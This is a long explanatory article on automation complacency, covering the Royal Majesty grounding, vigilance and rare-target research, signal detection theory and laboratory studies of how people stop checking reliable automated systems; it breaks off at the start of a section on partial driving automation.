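# Automation complacency: why people stop checking systems that seem reliable, and whether human-like AI would make it worse

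## Why watching for rare faults is hard

Automation complacency is a failure to properly supervise a machine that nearly always works. The supervisor, whoever has the job of noticing and correcting the machine's failures, checks it less than some stated standard requires, and so misses failures or notices them late. Checking means looking at evidence that does not come from the system's own report, so a glance at a green status light does not count. Psychologists and engineers have studied the problem mostly in cockpits, control rooms, clinics and cars, and it now arises with AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little human involvement. Part of the difficulty is that people are poor at watching for anything that hardly ever happens, whether or not a machine is involved.

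### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, on its way from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. The weather was clear and the sea calm. The officers on the bridge thought the ship was 17 miles from its actual position. No one was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the error began less than an hour out of port, when the cable to the GPS antenna came loose.

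Without satellite signals, the GPS receiver switched, by design, to dead reckoning, which estimated the ship's position from its speed and heading with no allowance for wind or current. Wind and sea then pushed the ship slowly westward for the rest of the voyage, well over thirty hours. The receiver signalled the change with chirps that lasted one second in total and with the letters SOL and DR in small characters on its screen, which was in a chart room behind the console where the officers sat. The installer had never connected the receiver's external alarm. The autopilot had its own loud alarm, set to sound if the GPS position and the autopilot's dead-reckoned position differed by more than 200 metres. But both positions now relied on the same speed and compass readings, so they matched until the ship reached the shoal.

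The crew could have discovered the GPS error using Loran-C, an older radio navigation system with its own receiver on board. It showed the true position at the moment of grounding, and the NTSB found no sign that it had malfunctioned earlier. Two of the three watch officers testified that they had compared it with the GPS from time to time; the third said he did not usually do this. The Board concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two. The chief officer remembered a gap of about one mile at 17:00 and 18:00, when the ship was probably more than ten miles off its track, so his comparison is hard to believe. The officers also marked the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, as the master required, but they took the coordinates from the GPS, so the chart could not reveal a GPS error.

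By the last evening, there was plenty of evidence from outside the bridge. The chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the first buoy of the Boston traffic lanes and assumed it was that buoy, though he couldn't see it by eye against the setting sun. It was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles from the one he expected. The officer who relieved him never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had, later explaining that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". When lookouts reported a yellow light, then some high red lights, and finally blue and white water dead ahead, he acknowledged the reports but did nothing about them.

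The NTSB blamed poor equipment design and inadequate training as well as the officers. It also noted that the GPS had worked well for three and a half years, and that the officers may have come to think they did not need a second source. In earlier GPS faults, the radar map had jumped about and the alarm had usually gone off, so someone who had seen only those faults had some reason to assume that the GPS was working when neither happened. The autopilot's manufacturer had warned in its manual that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly. A single accident, reconstructed from testimony, cannot show how much each of these causes contributed.

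### From doing a task to watching it

The officers on the Royal Majesty watched a machine work out the ship's position, a task that had given officers a running sense of where the ship was when they did it themselves. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described how this change affects people twelve years earlier in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discussed chemical plants and similar systems, with examples from flight decks.

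Bainbridge's argument starts with a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, usually monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong. Operators take over badly because their skills fade without practice. They also monitor badly because, on Bainbridge's reading of the laboratory evidence, even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm has failed. Making the operator keep a written log does not solve the problem either, since "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are", as happened with the hourly fixes on the Royal Majesty's chart.

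Bainbridge saw a more serious problem in asking operators to make sure that a computer is deciding correctly. Plant owners install the computer because it can take more into account than a person can, and faster, so nobody can follow its decisions in real time. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and if human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear why it should be good enough to overrule them.

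This second argument would apply even to a perfectly alert supervisor. The first depends on attention, and Bainbridge overstated it when she called monitoring for unlikely abnormalities "humanly impossible". In the experiments she had in mind, people got worse at monitoring, enough to matter, but still caught most of what they were looking for.

### The vigilance decrement

Those experiments began when the Royal Air Force asked why radar operators missed faint signals towards the end of a watch. Norman Mackworth, who published the first results in 1948, simulated the radar screen with a blank clock face. Its single pointer moved in small equal steps and, at irregular and fairly rare intervals, made a larger jump. His subjects watched it for two hours and reported the jumps. Their accuracy dropped by 10 to 15 per cent within the first half-hour and kept falling, more slowly, over the remaining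 ninety minutes.

Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare signals over time the vigilance decrement. Many laboratories have found it since. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of this work, reproduces curves from three of them, all with about thirty signals an hour. In one, detections fell from roughly 85 per cent to 75. In the other two, they fell from around 70 per cent to a little above 50, over 80 minutes in one and two hours in the other. Mackworth also looked for ways to stop the decline. A half-hour break, a telephone call in the middle of the watch, and telling people how they were doing all helped, but urging them to be especially attentive had no effect.

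Two explanations have received most of the attention. One is that watching is hard work that uses up a limited mental resource faster than it recovers. The other is that watching gives the mind too little to do, so it wanders. A tired supervisor would need rest under the first explanation, but perhaps more work under the second.

Physiological evidence seems at first to favour depletion. People on vigilance tasks have raised levels of adrenaline and noradrenaline, stress hormones that go with sustained mental effort, which one wouldn't expect if they were idling. See and colleagues also found in a 1995 meta-analysis that the ability to tell signals from everything else declined more on more demanding tasks. If boredom alone caused the decline, it should have been smaller on those tasks.

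The effect of interruptions is hard to explain by depletion. A telephone call restored performance even though it is hardly a rest, and in a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, thirty-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. A depleted resource seems unlikely to recover in half a minute, though a defender of depletion could say that it simply recovers fast. Mind-wandering explains the improvement more easily, because an interruption calls attention back to the task. The stress hormones don't settle the matter either, because the dullness of a task may itself make paying attention stressful. Klein and Feltmate side with those who expect no single explanation to cover every case, and on this evidence that seems right. Depletion fits fast, difficult tasks better, but mind-wandering fits slightly better in slow, uneventful ones, which include most supervision of reliable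 machines.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Someone who reports fewer faults late in a watch may have become worse at telling a fault from normal running, or less willing to say "fault" when in doubt. A count of missed faults can't distinguish between these explanations. Signal detection theory, which Tanner and Swets set out for psychologists in 1954, provides a way to separate them.

The theory assumes that each moment of a watch, or each item inspected, gives the observer a weaker or stronger impression of a fault. Faults give stronger impressions on average, but impressions vary enough that some normal items seem more fault-like than some faults. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions for faults and normal items, measured in standard deviations. The criterion is the strength of impression at or above which the observer reports a fault.

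Suppose normal items average 0 and faults average 2, each with a standard deviation of 1, so that sensitivity is 2. An observer who reports everything above a criterion of 1 catches 84% of faults, since only 16% of them fall more than one standard deviation below their average, and raises false alarms on 16% of normal items. If the observer becomes more cautious and moves the criterion to 2, hits fall to 50% and false alarms to 2.3%, but sensitivity is still 2. Converting each rate into standard deviations and subtracting the false-alarm figure from the hit figure gives a sensitivity of 1 − (−1) = 2 in the first case and 0 − (−2) = 2 in the second.

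When faults are rare, the choice of criterion becomes painful. The table applies the same observer to 1,000 items of which five are faulty.

| Criterion | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Faults found (of 5) | False alarms (of 995) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 16% | 4.2 | 158 |
| 2 | 50% | 2.3% | 2.5 | 23 |
| 3.65 | 5% | 0.01% | 0.25 | 0.1 |

The last row is included because the best criterion depends on how rare faults are. An observer who minds a miss and a false alarm equally makes the fewest errors by saying "fault" only when the item is more likely than not to be faulty, taking that rarity into account. If half the items are faulty, the criterion should be 1. If about one in eight is faulty, it should be 2. If five in a thousand are faulty, it should be near 3.65, and the observer will find only one fault in twenty, even with good eyesight and full effort. A supervisor for whom a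 miss is far worse than a false alarm should set the criterion much lower and accept dozens of false alarms for every fault found.

The first researchers to study whether observers become less sensitive or more cautious during a long watch disagreed. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory reported that observers became more cautious but no less sensitive, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity fell. In 1979, Parasuraman tried to reconcile these findings by proposing that caution grows in nearly every task, but sensitivity falls only when events come fast and the observer must compare each one with a remembered standard. A later meta-analysis by See and colleagues, covering 138 experimental conditions, found that sensitivity also fell in tasks well outside those limits.

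Some of those losses of sensitivity may be artefacts. Observers in vigilance experiments raise very few false alarms, so when they become more cautious, their hits can drop but their false alarms barely can. As Thomson and colleagues argued in 2016, the formula then shows a loss of sensitivity that never happened. Lapses of attention can also be mistaken for lost sensitivity, because a person who has looked away produces neither hits nor false alarms. McCarley and Yamani separated these effects in 2021 and found evidence of lower sensitivity, greater caution and more lapses. A later reanalysis of a large data set with their method again found more lapses, but no decline in sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate still think it unwarranted to dismiss loss of sensitivity altogether, though the increase in caution is the finding that has held up best.

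Craig offered a plausible reason for this in 1978. He argued that people begin a watch expecting more signals than they will get, and report less often as they learn the true rate. He found strong support for this in thirty published studies. If he was right, a good part of the vigilance decrement is learning, because watchers find out that signals are rare and come to need stronger evidence before they report one.

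### Rare targets in visual search

People are more likely to miss rare targets even when they haven't been watching for long. In a visual search, the image stays in view until the searcher decides to move on, so the misses don't happen because the target disappears too quickly. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for particular objects in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed about 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and about 30% when one picture in a hundred did. Later laboratory work has found this prevalence effect at less extreme rates too. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates of 40% or more among untrained searchers when at most one picture in ten held a target.

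People miss even rarer targets more often. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a baggage-screening game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared in more than 1% of cases, but only 27% of those that appeared in less than 0.15%. Unfamiliarity may explain part of that gap, since players who have rarely seen an item have a poorer idea of what it looks like.

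Some of the laboratory misses may be due to haste. A volunteer who has answered "nothing there" two hundred times in a row may press the key before they have finished looking, and experimenters who allowed people to correct their last answer found that they could catch such mistakes. Haste is probably not the whole explanation, because professionals, who have more at stake, also miss rare targets. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists studies that found the effect in trained radiologists and US airport security officers, and others in which drivers noticed road hazards less often once hazards became rare. Targets really are scarce in these settings. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, puts the rate in North American breast screening at three or four cancers per 1,000 women, and notes that screening misses 20 to 30% of breast cancers.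 Rarity doesn't explain all of those misses, because some tumours are hard to see.

The mechanism looks like the one in the worked example. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) points out that hits and false alarms typically both fall when targets are rare, which suggests that searchers use a stricter criterion. Searchers also give up sooner on pictures that seem empty. The results of attempted remedies fit this explanation. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including forcing people to slow down and having them search in pairs. The only one that raised the detection of rare targets was giving searchers short bursts in which targets were common and they got feedback, and this also raised false alarms.

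### Omission, commission and silent failure

People supervising an automated system can make omission errors, where they fail to act because the system raised no alert, and commission errors, where they follow its wrong advice despite available evidence against it. The Royal Majesty's officers made both. They did nothing about the faulty GPS because the position alarm never sounded, and the second officer kept to the course on the map display after the lookouts had told him about lights that should not have been there. Researchers use the term automation bias for the broader habit of relying on a system's output instead of looking for evidence oneself.

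The failure was what engineers call silent. It produced no effective warning, and it looked like success to anyone who did not check. Automation can make failures harder to notice. Bainbridge observed that an automatic controller may keep compensating for a developing fault, so that no trend shows until the process is beyond control, and she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Silent failures also make a system seem more reliable than it is. Reliability is the share of cases in which a system performs correctly, but the supervisor sees only its apparent reliability, which leaves out every unnoticed failure. The Royal Majesty's GPS appeared perfectly reliable until 22:25 on the second evening of the voyage.

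None of the laboratory findings so far shows complacency, because none of the subjects had a machine to rely on. Mackworth's subjects watched the pointer themselves, and the volunteers searching pictures of luggage had no software marking the suspicious bags. Vigilance can decline without any automation to trust, even in jumping spiders. In a 2019 experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, the spiders' detections fell from 57% to 40% over about twelve minutes. The Royal Majesty's officers copied down the GPS receiver's numbers every hour but did not properly compare them with the Loran-C receiver's. Tired attention does not explain that omission very well, because the officers were not straining to catch a faint signal. Trust in a machine with a good record might explain it, but testing that requires varying how well the machine works and seeing whether people check it less when it works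 better.

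## Automation complacency: less monitoring of machines that work

Accident investigators were using the word "complacency" well before anyone ran such a test. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System collects accounts of incidents from people who work in aviation, and in 1976 its coding manual listed complacency among the behaviours that analysts could mark in a report. The manual defined it as self-satisfaction that can make someone less vigilant, based on "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review of the research, still starts from that definition.

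An analyst reading a pilot's account can't see self-satisfaction, though, and has to guess at it from what the pilot missed. The explanation is then circular, because the missed fault is both the evidence of complacency and the thing complacency is supposed to explain. Earl Wiener, who studied cockpit automation, asked in the title of a 1981 paper whether the term was useful for air safety. He described complacency as a state of low suspicion, which is a clearer definition but no easier to observe.

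In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey give a working definition of complacency: a person monitors an automated system less than some standard requires, and performance observably suffers. The definition does not depend on how the pilot feels.

Complacency is hard to prove because doing so requires a standard for how often the person should have checked. Neville Moray pointed out that someone with several things to watch will miss some faults even if they divide their time in the best possible way. A miss alone therefore doesn't prove complacency. The standard might come from a written procedure or a calculation, and on some calculations quite a low rate of checking is reasonable. Most of the experiments set no standard and only compared groups of people who worked with different machines.

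### Constant and variable automation

The best-known comparison came from Parasuraman's laboratory at the Catholic University of America. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) gave 24 adults a simple flight simulation with three tasks on one screen. Participants used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window, and pumped fuel between tanks to hold the two main ones at a set level. The computer handled the third task, monitoring four temperature and pressure gauges.

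The pointer on one of the gauges moved off centre sixteen times in every ten minutes. Normally the computer detected this, lit a red warning light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When the computer missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to spot the stray pointer and press a key. After that the pointer went back to the centre anyway, so a person who had missed the fault had no way of knowing.

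For half the subjects, the computer's reliability stayed constant, at either 14 of 16 faults caught (87.5%) or 9 of 16 (56%). For the other half, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. Everyone completed four half-hour sessions, and for the last twenty minutes the experimenters shut the automation off to simulate a total breakdown.

Parasuraman and colleagues expected people to monitor a machine less closely if its performance stayed constant. They based this on the psychologist Ellen Langer's argument that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it, and that similar encounters later reinforce that view. A machine whose performance keeps changing is less likely to reinforce it.

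The groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but they did in every later block. After the fourth block, people with variable automation were catching more than 80% of the computer's failures, while detection stayed low for people with constant automation. Parasuraman and Manzey put the averages at 82% and 33%. The total breakdown made the constant group more alert, but that group still didn't catch up. Both groups had caught faults equally well, and at a high rate, when they practised without automation, so poor eyesight or slow learning can't account for the gap.

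If we take those averages at face value, the team with the more reliable computer caught fewer faults. A computer that always catches 14 faults in 16, backed by a person who catches a third of the rest, gives a total of about 14.7. The variable computer caught only 11.5 on average, but a person who catches 82% of the remainder brings the total to about 15.2. The difference is small and would be a poor reason to make machines worse on purpose, but it shows how much of the benefit of automation can be lost when a supervisor doesn't check.

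### Drowsiness or divided attention

The journal version, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), brought the total to 40 subjects and added an experiment in which people only had to monitor the gauges. They caught nearly all of the computer's failures, and did equally well whether its reliability was constant or variable.

Drowsiness during a long watch does not easily explain this. Watching only four gauges is duller than watching them while steering and managing fuel, so tired or bored subjects should have missed more failures when they had only the gauges to watch. The misses appeared only when other work competed for attention. The rarity of failures does not explain the misses either. Subjects whose computer stayed at 56% reliability had seven failures to find every ten minutes. The variable group had an average of four and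 a half but found a larger share.

More likely, people moved their attention to the tasks that weren't automated. The experimenters had encouraged this by telling subjects to concentrate on the tracking and the fuel because the monitoring was now automated. They also said that the automation was not completely reliable and that subjects had to supervise it. Some of the neglect therefore came from following instructions. But both groups heard the same instructions, so these can't explain why one group neglected the gauges more than the other.

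If this explanation is right, people with constant automation gave more attention to steering and fuel, so they should have done better at those tasks, but they didn't. The scores may have been too coarse to show the extra effort, or a little more attention to a joystick may not improve accuracy much. In a companion experiment with the same simulation, automating other tasks did make people steer more accurately, so freed attention can measurably improve performance, at least until practice erases the gain. The experimenters also had no proper record of where people looked. They had only watched them informally on video and noticed no consistent difference.

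### An experiment that found no complacency

An earlier experiment at the US Federal Aviation Administration had not found the effect. Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, had 40 students watch sixteen aircraft on a simulated radar screen for two hours. The students looked for two aircraft at the same altitude on the same flight path, and for any aircraft whose altitude reading had changed to three Xs. Half the students had a computer aid that announced the pairs at the same altitude. The experimenters warned these students that the aid would miss a few pairs. It missed two, one after about a quarter of an hour and the other near the end.

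The students with the aid found 35 of the 40 conflicts that it missed (two for each of the 20 students), and the students without it found 36. Those with the aid took longer over the first of the two failures, averaging 28 seconds against 14 for those without it, which is an instance of the first-failure effect. For the second failure, the times were 26 seconds with the aid and 24 without, too close to count as a difference. Thackray and Touchstone had predicted the opposite, that the students would grow more dependent on the aid as the session went on.

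The simplest explanation is that these students had only one task. They had no joystick to hold steady and no fuel to pump, so they could not shift the effort the aid saved them to anything else. The design also kept them looking at the altitudes. The aid did not point out the Xs, so students had to keep scanning the labels to find them, and the same labels showed the altitudes. Both groups found the Xs equally quickly, so the aid does not seem to have reduced their scanning at all.

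With so few failures, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, perhaps a difference of ten or fifteen percentage points, but it is very unlikely to have missed one as large as 82% against 33%. Together with the single-task experiment of 1993, it suggests that people supervise unreliable automation fairly well when supervision is their only task. This is only somewhat reassuring, since organisations usually automate a task so that its operator can do other work.

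### Does a better machine get less checking?

In the first experiment, people whose computer consistently caught 87.5% of faults and people whose computer consistently caught 56% did not differ significantly in how many failures they missed. Parasuraman and colleagues found this somewhat surprising. The result does not support the idea, implied by the word complacency, that people relax because a machine is good. However, each subgroup was very small, so the experiment could have detected only a large difference.

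Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto repeated the experiment as closely as they could in 2004, with 24 new participants, six to a condition. This time the level of reliability mattered. People whose machine had a constant reliability of 87.5% again missed the most failures, but people whose machine stayed at 56% did about as well as those whose machine's reliability varied. Bagheri and Jamieson suspected that their procedure had differed from the original, because they couldn't get every detail of it.

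They also compared only the ten-minute blocks in which the machine was 87.5% reliable for both groups, so everyone had the same number of failures to find. People who had seen the machine perform badly in other blocks still caught more failures. A good record and a consistent one therefore both seem to lower detection, whereas the original experiment had shown only the effect of consistency.

Other studies also link higher reliability to less monitoring. May and colleagues reported in 1993 that people caught more failures when automation was less reliable, though even with unreliable automation they did worse than people who monitored by hand. Singh, Tiwari and Singh tested 120 non-pilots, a far larger group than in any of the earlier studies, and found more complacency when reliability was high and constant. In a drone simulation with six video feeds, people looked more often and for longer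 at automation when it was right 50% of the time than when it was right 95% of the time. People probably check a more reliable machine less, but the evidence is more mixed than the evidence about the effect of constant reliability.

None of these machines was reliable by ordinary standards. A device that misses one fault in eight would be too unreliable for a cockpit, and people who supervise real equipment may go months without seeing a failure. In 1996, Robert Molloy and Parasuraman came closer to those conditions by having the automation fail only once in a session, either early or late. People were less likely to notice the failure when it came late. They may have tired, as people do on any long watch, or they may have learned that the machine worked. An experiment with one failure per person can't easily distinguish these explanations.

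### Pilots, controllers and practice

Most of the subjects so far were students or other volunteers with no training in the work they were imitating, but Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested fully qualified air traffic controllers. They worked in a simulation of a future system in which pilots would choose more of their own routes. A computer aid warned the controllers of conflicts, in which aircraft were likely to come too close to each other. When the aid worked, the controllers performed better and their mental workload fell. When it was inaccurate, they were worse at detecting a particular conflict than when they had no aid.

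In 2001, Galster and Parasuraman found that pilots qualified to fly on instruments also monitored automation poorly. Victor Riley, whose experiments Gawron describes, gave people a simple sorting task and an automated aid they could turn on or off. When he ran the experiment with pilots, a third of them kept using the aid throughout a period when it was failing. Riley measured whether pilots used the aid, not whether they checked it, but pilots who were checking it properly would presumably have turned it off.

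These results show that expertise does not eliminate complacency. The experiments did not give experts and novices the same task, so we can't conclude from them that experts are as complacent as novices.

Practice does not seem to help much. Singh, Tiwari and Singh gave their subjects either 30 or 60 minutes of training with the automation, and the longer training did not reduce complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded more generally that simple practice cannot overcome it. A plausible reason is that people who spend an extra half-hour with a machine that usually works mostly see it work, and in this simulation a person who overlooked a failure never found out about it.

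Later research has varied the kind of help the machine gives. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) concerns simulated air traffic control with two forms of automation, one that highlights aircraft that might conflict and another that takes over more of the decision. People were worse at detecting automation failures when the highlighting failed too, apparently because they had been relying on it to know where to look. Working highlights could help them catch the other system's mistakes, but a supervisor who uses one part of a machine to check another loses that check when both fail together. The officers of the Royal Majesty had a similar problem when the autopilot and the radar map both took the ship's position from a GPS receiver that had lost its signal.

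### Where people look

If complacency is a matter of attention, it should show in people's eye movements. Metzger and Parasuraman recorded where their controllers looked, and those who missed the conflict had looked less at the radar display than those who caught it. All of them used the same faulty aid, so this finding links checking to detection more directly than a count of missed failures can. But it is only a correlation, and a controller who was struggling with the rest of the job might have looked less at the radar for that reason.

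Bagheri and Jamieson also recorded eye movements, which the original experiment had not done. People whose automation was constantly and highly reliable went longer between looks at the gauges than any other group. Across all the measurements, people tended to catch fewer failures when they went longer between looks (a correlation of −0.57, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one).

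Each failure stayed visible for ten seconds, so the gaps between looks could matter a lot. If a person looked at the gauges at regular intervals and recognised a stray pointer whenever they looked at one, they would catch every failure by looking at least once every ten seconds. If they looked every 12 seconds, they would catch about 83%, close to the figure for variable automation. If they looked every 30 seconds, they would catch a third, close to the 33% in the original experiment. Real glances are less regular, but a fairly modest change in how often people look could produce the whole effect.

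Bagheri and Jamieson doubted that their subjects were complacent, for two reasons. First, the gaps between the subjects' looks at the gauges grew over the first half-hour but then shrank towards those of the other groups, whereas complacency should deepen as a machine's good record gets longer. This is the weaker objection, because the subjects had been told that the machine was imperfect and may have begun to suspect that they were missing something. People in this group had the least confidence in their own monitoring, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. Second, nobody had worked out how often a person should look at the gauges, so there was no standard for judging whether the subjects looked too rarely. This objection is fair, and it applies equally to the original experiment.

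People may miss failures even when they are looking in the right place. In the original simulation, the gauges sat at the edge of the screen, away from the joystick task, so people might have missed failures because the gauges were out of the way. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997), in *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency*, tested this by moving the gauges to the centre, and people still missed failures. In the same year, Duley and colleagues superimposed the gauges on the tracking display, so that anyone steering had both in the same line of sight, but this did not eliminate the problem either.

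People can evidently look at a display without taking in what it shows, as drivers sometimes do with road signs. The number of times a person glances at a display is therefore only an upper limit on how often they checked it. For the same reason, a designer can't make people check something just by putting it in front of them.

### Stated trust and the complacency questionnaire

How much people say they trust a machine is only weakly linked to how closely they monitor it. In Bagheri and Jamieson's replication, people who reported more trust left longer gaps between looks (a correlation of 0.34) and caught fewer failures (−0.39). Trust therefore accounted for about 12% of the variation in the gaps and 15% of the variation in failures caught. Average trust did not differ significantly between the groups, even though their detection rates did, but the experiment had too few participants to have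 much chance of revealing a difference. In two studies by Bailey and Scerbo (2007), people who trusted the system more were also less effective at monitoring aircraft displays for failures.

Part of the weakness may come from treating trust as one thing. Sato, Inman and colleagues (2023) combined three experiments in *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention*. They separated trust in how well the automation performs from trust in how it works and trust in its purpose. People with more trust in its performance looked at the automated gauges less often, but the other two kinds of trust had no such relation to how often people looked.

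In *Gaze transition entropy and automation trust in a multitasking workspace*, Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the eye movements that Sato and colleagues had recorded, measuring how well where a person was looking predicted where they would look next. People with more trust in the machine's performance moved their eyes more randomly. A pilot trained to scan instruments in a fixed order would have a very predictable gaze, so the finding may mean that trust makes checking less systematic as well as less frequent. But it describes the behaviour of the same people in a new way, so it isn't independent confirmation. Neither analysis repeats the comparison of constant with variable automation, and neither can show that trust causes people to look less.

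Psychologists have also tried to measure complacency as a personal trait. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman built the Complacency-Potential Rating Scale in the early 1990s from the answers of 139 undergraduates, and a further 175 gave similar results. People rate how far they agree with statements about everyday machines, such as that cash machines save time compared with a bank teller. The scale measures attitudes, so someone who agrees with these statements may still check a machine's work.

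High scorers do seem to be worse monitors. In a 2001 experiment by Prinzel and colleagues, also described by Gawron, 40 undergraduates did the same three kinds of task, and those who scored above the median on the scale were worse at noticing the automation's failures. But they were also worse at the tracking task, which they did by hand. If they had missed the failures because they were concentrating on tracking, they should have tracked better. Scores on the scale also correlated strongly with scores on a questionnaire about everyday lapses, such as failing to notice road signs (0.71), and on one about proneness to boredom (0.60). The scale may have identified absent-minded people, who would monitor poorly with or without automation.

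About 25 years later, other researchers wrote ten new questions that asked directly about monitoring and about using automation to cope with a heavy workload, and tested them on 475 people online. Only the monitoring questions predicted how often people said they would check various automated systems when busy (the correlation had a magnitude of 0.42). The systems were hypothetical, so the study measured only how often people expected to check. People may check less than they expect to, as the subjects in the flight simulator probably did.

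## How checking falls as a system becomes familiar

The subjects in the flight simulator spent a few hours with their computer, but someone who buys a car that steers itself may use it for years, so a habit of not checking has much longer to form. In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey presented a model of how that habit forms, which they assembled from earlier findings and did not test as a whole.

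### Learned carelessness

Parasuraman and Manzey's model begins with complacency potential, a person's tendency to leave a particular machine unwatched. This tendency depends both on the machine, especially its reliability and consistency, and on the person, including their attitude to technology. It affects behaviour when the person has other work to do. They then look at the underlying evidence less often, or look without taking it in, and so know less about what the machine is doing.

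Skipping a check does no harm if the machine is working properly at the time, and it lets the person finish other work sooner. But if the machine has failed, the person may miss the failure or act on bad output.

When unchecked work turns out fine, people become a little more inclined to leave it unchecked next time. Parasuraman and Manzey likened this to learned carelessness, a term the psychologists Dieter Frey and Stefan Schulz-Hardt used for the way people drop a precaution after skipping it several times without harm. When people notice a failure, they trust the system less and go back to checking.

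When a machine works 99% of the time, there are 99 successes to encourage less checking for every failure that might encourage more. Checking can therefore stay steady only if one noticed failure has far more effect than one success. A failure also has no such effect unless somebody notices it. Suppose a system fails in 10 of every 1,000 tasks, and each failure looks like a success unless someone checks the task. A supervisor who checks every task finds all ten failures and sees a system that is 99% reliable. One who checks half of them finds about five, so the system appears 99.5% reliable, and one who checks a tenth finds about one, so it appears 99.9% reliable. Checking less therefore makes the same system look more reliable, which is a reason to check it even less.

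An obvious failure doesn't have this effect. If a car swerves towards a barrier, the driver finds out even if they weren't watching. But in the 1993 simulator experiment, people never found out about the failures they missed, and those whose automation had constant reliability went on missing most failures.

### Trust after a visible fault

In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray used a simulated pasteurisation plant to study what corrects this process. Participants could control the plant's pumps and heater by hand or leave them to automatic controllers, and they regularly rated their trust in the system. Lee and Moray then made a pump malfunction.

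Trust fell when the fault appeared, but it didn't return to its old level as soon as the fault was gone. Lee and Moray described the pattern with an equation. Leaving out some of its terms, it is

trust now = a × (trust last time) + b × (how well the plant is running) − c × (size of the fault)

where a is between 0 and 1 and determines how long the past keeps its influence. Suppose, for illustration, that a is 0.6 and that a fault lowers trust by three points. One run later, trust is still 1.8 points lower than it would have been. After two runs the shortfall is about 1.1 points, and after four it is about 0.4. Recovery is slow, but it does come, so the caution that people learn from a single fault also wears off.

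An operator who doubts the automation may still leave it running if they have even less faith in their own ability. Lee's thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, covers four experiments with the plant that also tracked people's confidence in their own manual control. In 1994 Lee and Moray reported that people tended to use the automatic controllers when they trusted them more than they trusted themselves.

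These experiments measured trust and the choice of controller rather than checking, and stated trust only weakly predicts checking. Lee and Moray's operators could also see from the plant's output that something was wrong. If they had missed the fault, the run would have seemed good, and by the same equation their trust would have risen.

### Is the first failure the worst?

If people grow careless while a machine is working, they should handle its first failure worse than later ones. Researchers call this the first-failure effect.

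In 2015, Christopher Wickens and colleagues looked for evidence that an aid's first failure does more harm than later ones. People diagnosed faults in a simulated environmental control system with the help of an aid that gave correct advice on several trials in a row, then unexpectedly gave either wrong advice or none. People who got no advice took longer and were somewhat less accurate, and people who got wrong advice lost much more accuracy. The results show that a first failure after a run of good advice can seriously harm performance, but not that a second failure would have done less harm.

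Rovira and colleagues (2007) provide less direct evidence. They gave 18 people a simulated military targeting task with automated support that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. When the support recommended decisions, its mistakes reduced people's accuracy more in the 80% condition. People in that condition had experienced fewer failures when one occurred, but the study compared failure rates rather than the first failure with later ones.

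In Thackray and Touchstone's radar experiment, the aided students were clearly slower than the unaided ones only at the first failure. The gap closed at the second because the unaided students slowed down, while the aided students were hardly any faster, so the result is not clear evidence of the effect. The first failure may have put the aided students on their guard and kept them from slowing down too, as people do late in a watch, but the experiment can't show whether it did.

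Another, simpler reason people do badly at a first failure is that they don't yet know what the system's failures look like, so they may overlook one even while checking diligently. In the simulator, people with constant automation showed no sign of having learned from their first failure. This makes sense if people have to notice a failure before they resume checking, but is hard to explain if meeting one is enough. The first-failure effect is probably real for failures that people notice, though its size is uncertain. It gives little reason to expect checking to recover after failures that go unnoticed.

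### Drivers over four weeks

Researchers can follow people for longer when studying partial driving automation. These systems steer and control the car's speed, but the driver must keep watching the road and be ready to take over at any moment. That requirement gives researchers a standard for judging drivers' checking, which most of the laboratory experiments lacked.

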